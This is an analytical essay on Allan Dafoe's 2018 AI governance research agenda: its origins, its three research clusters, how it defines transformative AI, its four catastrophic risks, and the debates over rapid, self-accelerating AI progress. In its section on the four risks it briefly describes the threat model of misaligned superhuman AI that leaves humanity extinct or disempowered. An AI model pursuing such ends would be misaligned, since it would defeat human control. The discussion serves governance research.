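# The 2018 Oxford research agenda for AI governance

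## Who wrote the agenda and how it divides the field

*AI Governance*, by Allan Dafoe, is a research agenda of some fifty pages on how humanity should handle the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence. Dafoe, a political scientist at the University of Oxford, released version 1.0 on 27 August 2018. He posed open questions, answered very few of them, and sorted them into three groups, which he called clusters. The first covers what AI could do and how fast it will get there, the second covers how firms, governments and publics will compete and cooperate over it, and the third covers what people would build together if they cooperated well enough. He wrote for people who might join the field, where scholarly attention, in his words, "remains negligible".

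### The institute and the program

Dafoe wrote the agenda at the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded at Oxford in 2005 to study large questions about the human future, including extinction. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history, Sandberg (2024) describes how AI came to dominate the institute's work. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its members then came to think that a technical solution might not be enough, because putting safe AI into practice raised separate problems.

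Dafoe came to those problems from the study of war. As an assistant professor at Yale, he had worked on the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal democracies not to fight one another) and on reputation and honor as motives for war. He told an audience in Boston in 2017 that most wars are small but most of the people who die in wars die in the few largest ones, so a research group that wanted to reduce the harm would start with the world wars. He then applied the same reasoning to AI. His training also shows in the agenda's vocabulary. First-mover advantages, commitment problems and the security dilemma are all terms from the theory of international conflict.

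In 2016, before the program existed, Dafoe and Carrick Flynn, a project manager at the Future of Humanity Institute, set up a loose group called the Global Politics of AI Research Group. It had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers, according to the institute's *Annual Review 2016* (2016). The institute planned to recruit an international relations specialist from a leading American university the following year, and Dafoe joined in 2017. The institute announced the Governance of AI Program in its round-up of the last quarter of 2017, with Bostrom and Dafoe as co-directors. The program, later known as GovAI, now dates its founding to Yale in 2016 and its start as an Oxford center to 2018.

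GovAI was small. Its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) lists five full-time researchers, a network of affiliates in the United States and Europe, and two project managers who together filled one and a half posts. The program had $276,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and worked with the political scientist Baobao Zhang on a further grant of $250,000. The report also mentions £13.3 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy, but that money went to the whole institute. Much of it went unspent because, according to Sandberg, the philosophy faculty, to which the institute belonged, first lacked the staff to process new hires and then froze hiring.

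### A document made of questions

Dafoe finished a first draft in July 2017, and version 1.0 followed in August 2018. Sandberg's history says the agenda was published in 2017, but only the draft dates from that year. Dafoe takes responsibility for most of the text in a footnote and says that others, mostly people affiliated with the program, gave substantial input on several portions. He thanks nearly forty people by name and gives special thanks to thirteen of them, including Bostrom, Flynn, Dario Amodei (then at OpenAI and now the head of Anthropic), Jan Leike of DeepMind, and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, the institute's most important funder. The longer list includes some established scholars of international relations, such as Duncan Snidal and Robert Trager. Still, the questions came largely from people who already took extreme risks from AI seriously, including people who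 paid for the research.

The document opens with six disclaimers. Dafoe warns that he concentrates on extreme risks and that this is an introduction to the field, not *the* introduction; a newcomer may need several months to get up to speed. He concedes that the text is neither parsimonious nor comprehensive and can feel like a "firehose" of questions. Because it is also long and dense, he suggests skimming most of it. He declines to rank the questions, writing that he could tell any one person what to work on, but that a community of researchers should spread out over a vast range of work. Finally, he admits that he covers subjects beyond his expertise, some more briefly than they deserve, and invites specialists to write short reviews of whatever he has neglected.

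The agenda is hard to fault for omissions because its author warned that there would be some. Readers can still question how much weight it gives each topic and whether it divides the field well.

### Governance and safety

The agenda's most basic division is between AI governance and AI safety. Dafoe defines AI governance as the study of how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems, focusing on its political, economic, military and ethical sides. He describes the AI governance *problem* as the practical one of devising global norms, policies and institutions so that people develop and use advanced AI beneficially. AI safety has the same goal but deals with the technical question of how to build the systems, while governance deals with the institutions and circumstances in which people build and use them.

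A method that makes a model accept correction from its operators belongs to safety, while governance covers whether a company gives its engineers the extra months they need to apply it. Dafoe's list of what governance should secure for the people who build and use AI includes time, training and an organizational home, as well as the right incentives and worldview.

In another footnote he says that all the work needed to build beneficial AI can be divided between the two, with no overlap. Taken literally, this means governance includes everything that is not engineering, from voting rules to tax law to the habits of scientists, which helps explain why the agenda is so sprawling.

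The two categories overlap more than the footnote suggests. In the agenda's chapter on safety, Dafoe asks whether developers could separate a machine's objectives from its capabilities. If they could, non-experts would find it easier to judge a system politically, and inspectors could check it without learning so many of the developer's technical secrets. This is an engineering problem with a political purpose, so it fits both categories. Researchers now call such work "technical governance", which GovAI lists among its focus areas in late 2026 and which means technical work that could help with policy problems. Dafoe's distinction still sorts most research correctly.

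The vocabulary was also recent, though the definitions make it sound established. In his Boston talk, Dafoe had named AI safety and AI *strategy* as two broad ways to reduce the risk from AI. Governance was one topic within strategy, alongside races, military uses and economic nationalism. By the following summer, "governance" had become the name of the whole field.

### Three clusters and a city

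Dafoe explains his three clusters by comparing them to planning a new city. Studying the technical landscape is like learning about building materials, including how strong steel is, what it costs and where the price is heading. Studying AI politics is like understanding the developers, residents and businesses, who want different things, may harm one another in pursuing them, and need ways to cooperate. AI ideal governance is like working out which combination of infrastructure, laws and norms would make the best city, and drawing up master plans attractive enough for these groups to converge on one.

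The table sets out how Dafoe subdivides each cluster and which kinds of expertise he thinks it needs.

| Cluster | Numbered sections | Expertise | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical landscape | 1. Mapping technical possibilities; 2. Assessing AI progress; 3. AI safety | AI, economic modeling, statistics, technology forecasting, history of technology, expert elicitation, scenario planning, neuroscience and evolution | 19 pages |
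| AI politics | 4. Domestic and mass politics; 5. International political economy; 6. International security | Domestic politics, international relations, national security | 14 pages |
| AI ideal governance | 7. Values and principles; 8. Institutions and mechanisms; 9. Positive visions | Ethics, psychology, public opinion, culture and religion (for values); political science, political economy and political theory (for institutions) | 4 pages |

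Expert elicitation means getting usable estimates from specialists, for instance by asking them for probabilities and combining the answers. Neuroscience and evolution are on the list for the technical landscape, presumably because brains are the one working example of general intelligence. For AI politics, Dafoe adds these methods to the list of subjects: mathematical and informal theory, historical and contemporary case studies, statistics, scenario planning, and close contact with the firms and governments under study. He names no discipline for the positive visions, which are meant to communicate a simple and appealing picture of what everyone stands to gain from cooperating.

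None of the lists of expertise includes law. This is odd, because the questions often concern treaties, constitutions and the legal tools a state could use on a company, and because Flynn had a law degree. The Center for the Governance of AI did later include law among its subjects, when it described itself in January 2019.

Dafoe calls the clusters complementary and expects most work to touch more than one. Inspection of AI projects, for example, involves all three. The technical landscape covers whether an outsider can observe that a system is safe. If outsiders can't, or can only do so by reading the developer's code, rival states have a strong reason to refuse inspectors, and that refusal falls under politics. Ideal governance covers who should run an inspectorate, what voting rules it should use, and how to protect it from capture by one member. Designing an inspectorate has little value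 if the technical findings are discouraging, which is why Dafoe calls the technical landscape a foundation for the other two clusters.

Politics also shapes the technology, since governments and firms decide what to fund. Ideal governance affects politics too, because powerful actors may cooperate sooner if they are shown a long-term plan that respects their interests. Dafoe uses this argument to justify the ideal governance cluster, which might otherwise look like idle speculation. But it gets only four pages, and he says it was the least developed of the three clusters, both in the agenda and among the people working on AI governance.

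The analogy is also incomplete. It includes engineers who study steel, people who study the quarrels, and planners who draw the finished city, but no city hall to decide which permits to issue this year.

### How policy fell out of the scheme

That gap can be traced through the talks Dafoe gave while he was revising the draft, during which only the third cluster's name changed.

In *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a workshop at a machine learning conference in December 2017, Dafoe called this area "AI Governance". It covered values, principles and the design of institutions, but also practical diplomatic work that could begin immediately, such as verifying agreements, finding incentives for creating a governing body, and studying earlier attempts at joint control. These case studies included CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal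 of 1946 to place atomic energy under an international authority.

The following month he spoke at CISAC, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and kept the name. In the abstract, available in CISAC's *Governing the AI Revolution* (2018), he posed two questions for the cluster: what options are available for the global governance of AI, and what should we work towards? The first is about the present and can be answered with a list of things that governments could do.

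In a podcast interview, *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, by Wiblin and Harris (2018), Dafoe defined "AI governance" differently, by asking what people should cooperate to build if they were able to coordinate. The interview came out in May 2018, but he had recorded it some time earlier, so the practical and hypothetical definitions probably coexisted for a while.

In August the cluster became "AI ideal governance", and its definition kept the hypothetical question but dropped the one about available options. Three days after version 1.0 appeared, Creighton (2018) still used the old name in *Governing AI*, an article for the Future of Life Institute based partly on the podcast.

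The change had the obvious benefit that a field called AI governance no longer had a part with the same name. Some of the practical material, namely verification, enforcement and the lessons of the Baruch Plan, moved into AI politics, where it became the section on avoiding or ending a race between countries. But the agenda no longer had a place for the ordinary policy questions of what a legislature should pass, or what a company should commit to, in the next year or two. Dafoe seems to have meant to include them. At the start of the chapter on the technical landscape he refers to "our later study of AI politics, ideal governance, and policy", yet no part on policy follows. The omission is awkward because he justifies the research in the abstract partly on the ground that leaders of governments and firms are asking for policy guidance.

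Jade Leung, one of GovAI's researchers, told Creighton that the team did not have robust and concrete recommendations for the near term because the whole problem was so uncertain. Foundational analysis had to come first. That was a fair reason for a group of five to stay silent, and silence was better than false confidence. But earlier in 2018 GovAI had largely prepared a long report on the malicious use of AI, which proposed ways to prevent and mitigate such use. The researchers were therefore already doing policy work that had no heading in the agenda's scheme.

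In his 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe added "policy" as a fourth item beside the three clusters and described it as the translation of long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. The agenda had included the idea that societies might commit today to redistributing future wealth under ideal governance. The slides list a more practical version of that idea, the "windfall clause", under policy. The clause is a promise by firms to share their profits with all of humanity once they pass a very high threshold, say a trillion dollars a year. The researchers working on it had to ask whether the law allows a company to make such a promise and who should receive the money. A paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn on what good policy for superintelligent AI would have to achieve stayed under ideal governance.

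The same slides separate two meanings of "governance" that the agenda had treated as one. The descriptive meaning is the set of processes by which people make and carry out decisions, including norms, policies, institutions and laws. The normative meaning is a *good* set of such processes, one that is effective, legitimate, inclusive and able to adapt. The August 2018 scheme had one cluster for the normative meaning and spread the descriptive meaning across the other two.

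GovAI was based at the Future of Humanity Institute until 2021, when it left Oxford and became an independent nonprofit with Ben Garfinkel, one of its early researchers, as director. Sandberg attributes the move to restrictions imposed by the philosophy faculty's administration. The faculty had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

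## Which AI and which risks the agenda chose to study

Dafoe chose to focus the agenda on transformative AI, which he defines as advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. Other people already used "transformative" for much larger changes and for much smaller ones, and he explains in a long footnote why he settled on a level between them.

### Three thresholds

Open Philanthropy set the highest threshold. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He was deciding where to give money, so he began by asking which developments in history had been most significant and whether AI could match them.

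Because that definition leaves so much to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed one. AI could meet it in any of three ways. AI systems could become able to do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. They could become able to perform, at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half its wages. Or a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could become the main driver of the transition. He wanted a broader term than AGI or superintelligence because a system might change the world by outperforming people in only a few domains, such as forming scientific hypotheses and designing experiments to test them.

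Ordinary business language had the lowest threshold for calling AI transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) collected examples from 2018, including a report by the consultancy Deloitte on how AI was transforming finance and a White House statement that it was quickly transforming American life and business.

Muehlhauser reports in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people underestimate the threshold in the foundation's definition. They take it to mean something like a "4th industrial revolution", a phrase that usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. They changed far more after the industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

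Dafoe gives two reasons for choosing the middle. A wider concept lets researchers contribute to and learn from the general conversation about AI, most of which is not about revolutions. It also keeps them alert to small beginnings, since the first domesticated plants and the first steam engines would not have looked revolutionary to most people. He adds two cases of poor foresight in another footnote. It took about ten years for penicillin to get a convincing demonstration and a major funder. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and the two of them flew two years later.

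Dafoe admits that a wider concept may dilute researchers' efforts and distract them from the most important impacts. The agenda does have this problem, since its subjects range from whether Canada can keep the returns on its AI investments to whether humanity will survive.

Whether mass surveillance counts as transformative AI depends on the threshold. Under a loose definition, almost any working product counts, since even a camera system that lets department stores dismiss half their guards has reorganized an industry. Dafoe's threshold requires a radical shift in power. He thinks that search queries, emails, location tracking and face recognition may soon reveal enough about people's behavior, intentions and social networks to strengthen whoever can use the information, and plausibly to reinforce authoritarian governments, which would meet his threshold. He doesn't treat this outcome as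 settled, since surveillance could also help countries verify agreements about AI, and cryptography might let investigators search data for evidence of a crime without decrypting it.

Karnofsky's threshold is harder to reach. He lists surveillance among the technologies that could qualify, but writes that whether a dramatic leap in surveillance would count depends on how it played out. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge that the surveillance already possible when they wrote still falls far short, even though it might permanently change how well authoritarian governments can suppress dissent. Dafoe's agenda would therefore include a state that could watch its whole population, while Karnofsky's definition probably would not. The middle threshold gives the more sensible result here, because researchers who waited for a change on the scale of the industrial revolution would miss the years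 in which a legislature could still restrict such surveillance.

The example also shows a flaw in Dafoe's definition of transformative AI, which, taken literally, leaves out a danger he considered extreme. The definition covers only *advanced* AI, by which he means systems substantially more capable than those of 2018. But he told Wiblin and Harris that it would not be very hard to use existing technology to build a full system for monitoring the public, and that extreme risks could emerge even if algorithms and chips stopped improving.

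Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone object more generally that the term "transformative AI" is too vague, since it is unclear what would count as a *radical* change in welfare, wealth or power. They find Karnofsky's comparison to the industrial revolution more specific, but say it is still unclear what would be "comparable". Drawing on economic history, they propose three levels of transformation. A technology can permanently alter one important area of life, as nuclear weapons altered war, spread through the whole economy, as electricity did, or change the nature of civilization, as farming did. All three levels involve what they call practically irreversible change, which no group could undo even with the will, knowledge and resources to try.

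The complaint is fair, and irreversibility is a useful addition because it directs attention to what people need to settle before a technology spreads. The vagueness is acceptable for choosing a research topic but not for forecasting the year in which transformative AI will arrive. Karnofsky's detailed definition works better for forecasts because it includes shares of jobs and wages that one could at least try to measure.

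### The motivating scenario and the four risks

To explain why the work is urgent, Dafoe describes a hypothetical situation a year in the future. A leading AI lab believes that profound progress may be near, and that with a big push it could probably develop techniques within 6 to 24 months that give it new superhuman capabilities in strategic domains. These could include lie detection, the mapping and manipulation of social networks, cyber-operations, intelligence analysis, persuasion, engineering and possibly AI research itself. Everyone in this scenario knows that breakthroughs are likely, but not which capability will come first, how several small ones might combine, or how hard it will be to build the systems safely.

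Dafoe defines the governance problem as preparing for this scenario, along with every other high-stakes implication of advanced AI. Two years is a short time to negotiate a treaty from nothing, so researchers have to work out beforehand what to advise the lab and the governments around it. The scenario also centers on one lab that sees the change coming and can take advice. It leaves out the slow spread of weaker systems through thousands of firms, which the agenda also covers.

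Dafoe then names four sources of catastrophic risk and thanks the researcher Daniel Dewey for this framing. One is robust totalitarianism, in which lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors shift control from the public to elites, especially leaders. Such a regime could be unusually hard to remove. Dafoe pointed out to Wiblin and Harris that authoritarian governments have often fallen because soldiers would not fire on citizens, but a dictator with autonomous weapons would not need the soldiers' consent.

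If AI gave a large advantage to whoever struck first, or seemed likely to shift power suddenly, a great power might attack another while it still could. Crises could also become so fast and confusing that leaders started a war without intending to. In the interview, Dafoe gave the example of missile submarines, which protect their owner because enemies can't find them. Satellites and undersea sensors might reveal most of these submarines. Hypersonic missiles would also shorten the time for deciding whether to retaliate, so each side would have more reason to fear waiting.

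Misaligned superhuman AI is the danger best known from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. In this scenario, people build systems that are broadly better than humans but don't fully share human values, and humanity dies out or permanently loses much of what it cares about. Dafoe considers this much more likely if labs and countries are racing one another.

The last risk, value erosion from competition, can happen without a sudden disaster. When companies or countries must keep choosing between what they ultimately care about and what keeps them competitive, those that stick to their values lose wealth and power to those that adapt, until little of the original values remains. In a September 2020 essay, Dafoe described this as a general form of the pressure to cut corners on safety, in which competitors may sacrifice any human value. He suggested that global economic competition may already be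 eroding privacy, relative equality and non-monopolistic markets. Each of these examples needs its own evidence, since competition can also break up monopolies.

Of the four risks, only misalignment requires broadly superhuman AI. Narrow systems could track submarines or dissidents, and value erosion depends more on how fierce the competition is than on any particular system. The list has no separate entry for small groups that use AI to cause mass harm, an obvious candidate because members of GovAI had just worked on a long report about malicious use. Dafoe does mention "catastrophically dangerous technologies" a few pages later.

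### Externalities and the case for institutions

Dafoe describes the four risks as negative externalities, meaning harms that fall on people other than those responsible. For example, a factory that pollutes a river harms the people downstream. Governments usually make the polluter pay or ban the discharge. Dafoe expects the externalities of AI to be harder to manage because they may be extreme and hard to predict, and will cross borders and generations. Harms like these are hard to regulate because no court has power over every country, and people who haven't been born can't sue or vote.

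In perhaps the agenda's boldest claim, he writes that building the right institutions, which for him include norms and political arrangements, is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with these risks adequately. Without them, he writes, dealing with the risks may take a technical miracle.

The externality label fits value erosion best, since each competitor's adaptation puts pressure on all the others and nobody intends the result. It fits misalignment only in part. A developer who risks everyone's lives would suffer only a small fraction of the loss, which is a classic externality. But a tax wouldn't correct a developer's mistaken belief that a system is safe. The label fits totalitarianism worst, because a repressive ruler seeks control deliberately rather than producing it as a side effect. The remedies for repression are constitutions and divided power,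 which have little in common with a pollution tax.

Dafoe's claim that good institutions are necessary is easiest to defend for totalitarianism and war. Better engineering does little to prevent either and can make both worse. A surveillance system, for example, is more dangerous to the people it watches when it works reliably. For misalignment, the claim depends on how hard safety turns out to be. Dafoe's chapter on safety includes the view that companies will have good commercial reasons to build safe systems, just as they don't want to build bridges that fall down. If that view is right, the institutions that matter for preventing misalignment already exist.

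The claim that they are sufficient is weaker. If engineers can't find a way to make superhuman AI safe, no institution can do it for them. Governments could only hold the technology back, perhaps for decades, and doing so would require a very powerful authority that could itself become tyrannical. Dafoe sees this danger and asks later in the agenda how to build a government that won't become totalitarian.

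Dafoe's claim about "the right institutions" is also somewhat circular. The right institutions are presumably the ones that work, and he counts norms and political arrangements among them, so it is hard to think of evidence that would refute him. The claim is a good reason to study institutions but is little help in deciding which ones to build. Testing it requires replacing "the right institutions" with something specific, such as a particular inspectorate or liability rule.

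### Extreme risks and present harms

Many people in machine learning thought that the field should not concentrate on such risks. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?*, Krakovna (2018) says she often heard that worries about superintelligence distract from real problems such as algorithmic bias or data privacy. She responded by asking what resources, such as media attention, the two kinds of work compete for.

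In his first disclaimer, Dafoe writes that concentrating on extreme risks does not necessarily imply that they are probable or that they are the most important ones. He puts risks ahead of opportunities because risks are often more time-sensitive, because markets are less likely to deal with them, and because many people dislike losses so much that preventing them does a lot for welfare. He focuses on extreme risks rather than moderate ones because he is addressing scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already give priority to extreme stakes. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

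This identifies the agenda's audience but gives other readers no reason to share that audience's priorities. Prunkl and Whittlestone make a similar criticism in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They praise Dafoe's preface for stating his priorities openly, but add that he could have explained his reasoning further. Dafoe gives some of that reasoning in his introduction, where he argues that the world neglects these possibilities partly because so much of their effect would fall on other countries and later generations.

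Prunkl and Whittlestone also think that the distinction between "near-term" and "long-term" camps is a poor one, because it mixes up how advanced the AI systems are with how distant, how certain and how extreme their effects are. They chart research groups by the capabilities of the systems they study and by how far off the impacts are. They place AI Now, a research institute at New York University, at current systems and immediate impacts. They place GovAI mostly at long-term impacts, of present systems as well as advanced ones.

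GovAI's position on the chart partly answers the objection. Dafoe's December 2017 slides included job losses, mass surveillance and nuclear instability in a list called "Some Extreme Challenges from Near-Term AI". He chose his subjects by how severe the harm could be, and several were already visible.

Dafoe mostly left to others the harms that are present but limited in scale, such as a biased hiring program. He mentions that Google's photo software had labeled Black people as gorillas to make the point that Google's solution, removing the label, will not scale or generalize. Someone the software had insulted might want a different discussion. Some of this disagreement is moral, and better terminology won't settle it. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that someone who believes the worst off should come first is likely to work on fairness whatever the odds of a catastrophe.

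Other researchers argued that people working on near-term and long-term AI issues should want each other's work to succeed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) wrote in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that policies and collaborations for today's issues could significantly affect long-term outcomes, and that people working on today's issues could use the long-term group's forecasts and contingency plans. Dafoe had made much the same point about security, describing many near-term challenges as "lite" versions of transformative ones. *Bridging the gap*, a paper on AI policy, proposes an "incompletely theorized agreement", a legal idea in which people agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, both camps could support a rule that companies must test a system before release.

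*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on whether alarming predictions about AI crowd out other concerns. More than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain saw different accounts of AI's risks, and their concern about present problems stayed high even after dramatic warnings. This is good evidence against the distraction argument in public opinion. It doesn't cover grants or parliamentary time, where money or hours spent on one subject can't be spent on another.

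Extreme warnings may also do little to mobilize the public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that campaigns centered on human extinction have not produced sustained mobilization. They find that public concern rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. This is more of a problem for campaigners than for Dafoe, who was writing for researchers.

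### Accidents, misuse and structure

The four risks are bad outcomes, and researchers also needed to explain how a technology leads to them. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) observed that most analysts divided the subject into misuse and accidents. Misuse means that someone uses AI unethically, for instance by faking a video to disrupt politics. An accident occurs when a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person who should have had better motives or taken more care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a structural perspective, which means studying how technology changes the situation people face and how that situation influences what they do with the technology.

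Their historical example is the European railroad system before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all, which contributed to the outbreak and scale of the war. The railroads worked as intended, and nobody had to misuse them. AI could similarly affect nuclear deterrence if it made hidden missiles easier to find, and any resulting war might not involve AI systems.

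Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an accident. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in 2018, investigators found that the car had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an overly sensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting the unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

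This argument supports Dafoe's earlier emphasis on institutions. If correcting one reckless actor barely reduces the danger, people need rules that change everyone's behavior together. Within a country, regulators and courts can often provide them. No comparable authority exists between countries, although states have still agreed on the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer.

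Some researchers later treated "structural risk" as a third category and discussed how much of the total danger belonged in it. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, an online post written with Jess Whittlestone, argues that this is a misunderstanding, because one can look at any risk structurally. The Uber crash, for example, involved bad incentives and some incompetence. In a later comment, the post's main author said that even sorting risks into accident, misuse and structure was confusing, and preferred to remember that malice, incompetence and incentives often combine.

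People also disagree about whether the word "accident" implies that nobody is to blame, as participants did in *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong. Rohin Shah observed there that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure as a perspective from the start, and it is more useful as a perspective than as a category.

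### Three perspectives on advanced AI

In his 2020 essay, Dafoe described three ways people picture advanced AI. In the superintelligence perspective, one or a few agents have abilities vastly beyond those of humans, perhaps after a very rapid takeoff. In the ecology perspective, there is a diverse global population of AI systems, some like agents and others like services or corporations, which together may exceed human abilities at important tasks. Dafoe cites Robin Hanson's *Age of Em*, about a world in which competing machine minds have displaced humans economically, and Eric Drexler's *Comprehensive AI Services*, which predicts many narrow superhuman services instead of a single general agent. In the general-purpose-technology perspective, AI is like steam power or electricity, and even mundane systems can transform economies, armies and politics. Dafoe thinks this perspective is closest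 to how most economists and policy analysts see AI.

People's view of which picture is likely affects where they should put their effort. If superintelligence will soon emerge from rapid self-improvement, it makes sense to concentrate on AI safety and on the few groups most likely to build it. The agenda's motivating scenario in 2018 leans toward this picture. If the danger is spread across many systems and institutions, the field also needs people who understand nuclear command or antitrust law. Dafoe wanted a portfolio that covered all three pictures. He hoped the community would build dense connections to computer science, social science and policymaking rather than work in isolation.

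Dafoe justified this breadth with the concept of a risk factor, which makes a catastrophe more likely without directly causing it. Spending on policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than spending on chemotherapy. Similarly, a decline in democracies' ability to deliberate could leave them less able to handle advanced AI. This defends the middle threshold better than the agenda's footnote does, because it explains why someone who cares only about the most extreme outcomes should still study changes well short of an industrial revolution. But it also makes any topic difficult to exclude, since almost any social problem could weaken a country's ability to cope. Dafoe conceded that setting priorities becomes harder, and more important, once researchers give some weight to most areas.

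Dafoe (2022) kept this wide range in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. He began with AI as a general-purpose technology and then described possible changes greater than the nuclear or industrial revolution. The 2018 agenda had already allowed for changes that large, especially from superintelligence.

Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI, however, has lasted better. Economists adopted it in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *ETAI White Paper* (2024) and added that the transition would be much faster than the earlier revolutions. The same definition appears on the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* page, a reference for safety researchers, and on the website of Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In 2025 and 2026, specialists who write "transformative AI" usually mean something on the scale of the industrial revolution, while businesses still use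 "transform" for almost any change in how people work.

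## Mapping what advanced AI could do

Dafoe's focus on transformative AI meant he needed to know what such systems might be able to do and in what order those abilities might arrive. He first asks whether AI progress will at some point become rapid and broad, with systems improving suddenly across a wide range of tasks. If so, most transformative capabilities would arrive together, and research on their sequence would be unproductive. Asking whether AI that finds software flaws will precede AI that helps negotiate treaties is worthwhile only if the two are likely to arrive years apart.

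How governments should prepare also depends on whether AI capabilities arrive one at a time or together. If they arrive together, governments have to work out their responses in advance, because they can't learn from the first capability before they face the second.

### How progress could become rapid and broad

Dafoe lists several ways that AI could gain many abilities at about the same time, and says that they overlap. Many tasks may depend on one common capability, so a developer who achieves it could do all of them. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, had already led to progress of this kind, on a modest scale, in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and game playing. Dafoe thought a big advance in transfer learning, where a system applies what it learned on one task to another, might do the same. Several technologies could also arrive close together because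 they help one another or depend on the same unsolved problem.

Other mechanisms involve complements, inputs that are of little use without one another. Progress stalls while one is missing, however good the others are, and can jump once it arrives. Powered flight, for instance, seems to have needed a good enough internal-combustion engine.

Dafoe illustrates this in a footnote with the function progress = MIN(X, Y, Z), where progress equals the smallest of three inputs. Suppose X stands for algorithms, Y for data and Z for computing power. If X = 0, Y = 1 and Z = 1, progress is 0. A discovery that raises X to 1 also raises progress to 1, because it removes a bottleneck. If X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1, the computing power is an overhang, a stock of something useful that nobody can use yet. Better algorithms alone would leave progress at MIN(1, 0, 1) = 0, and it would reach 1 only when Y also rose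 to 1.

Overhangs make jumps bigger. If X is at 2 and the other inputs are at 10, a breakthrough that raises X to 10 multiplies progress by five. If the other inputs were at 3, the same breakthrough would raise progress only from 2 to 3. As long as X stays at 2, raising computing power from 10 to 1,000 does not increase progress.

Dafoe's examples of overhangs include computers that their owners could repurpose after an algorithmic breakthrough, and poorly secured computers that an aggressive group could seize. He also mentions powerful algorithms that nobody has discovered, and digitized textbooks and web pages that AI systems could not yet read. Developers have since trained language models on much of that text. Complements can also reinforce each other. Better language understanding makes it cheaper to build datasets from the internet, which could improve transfer learning, which could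 further improve language understanding.

Radical increases in investment could also speed up progress, though in the MIN function money helps only if it buys the scarce input. Another mechanism is that a trained system may need far less computing power to run than it took to train. If training takes thousands of times as much computing power as running one copy, the developer can run thousands of copies on the same machines as soon as training ends, which quickly turns a new capability into a large workforce.

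Finally, AI could speed up AI research, so that each generation of systems helps produce the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" in the 1960s. Dafoe's condition for it is an "autoregressive parameter persistently above 1". Suppose each improvement leads to another *a* times as large. With *a* = 0.8, the improvements are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, and their total never exceeds 5. With *a* = 1.2, the tenth improvement is already more than five times the first, and the total grows without limit. The word "persistently" matters because *a* could start above 1 and fall as researchers run out of easy discoveries.

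### The dispute in 2018 and the evidence in 2026

Dafoe names Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute on the side of rapid general progress. He names as skeptics the economist Robin Hanson, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, Katja Grace and her project AI Impacts, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, and adds that most mainstream views were implicitly skeptical too. The skeptics could point out that progress in AI, as in technology generally, tended to be gradual, piecemeal, uneven and spread across many places.

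Dafoe describes the skeptics as arguing against *spatially local* rapid progress, in which one project or place pulls far ahead of everyone else. This is a narrower claim than saying progress will be slow. Christiano, for example, expected very fast change but thought the world economy would visibly accelerate first. The speed of progress and its concentration are separate questions that call for different policies.

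In 2018, AI contributed too little to AI research for anyone to observe a speedup, but by 2026 it contributed a lot. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce published research from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the test fifteen months later. The company concedes that public benchmarks can't measure how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that doing so requires evidence from inside the labs.

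The best such evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

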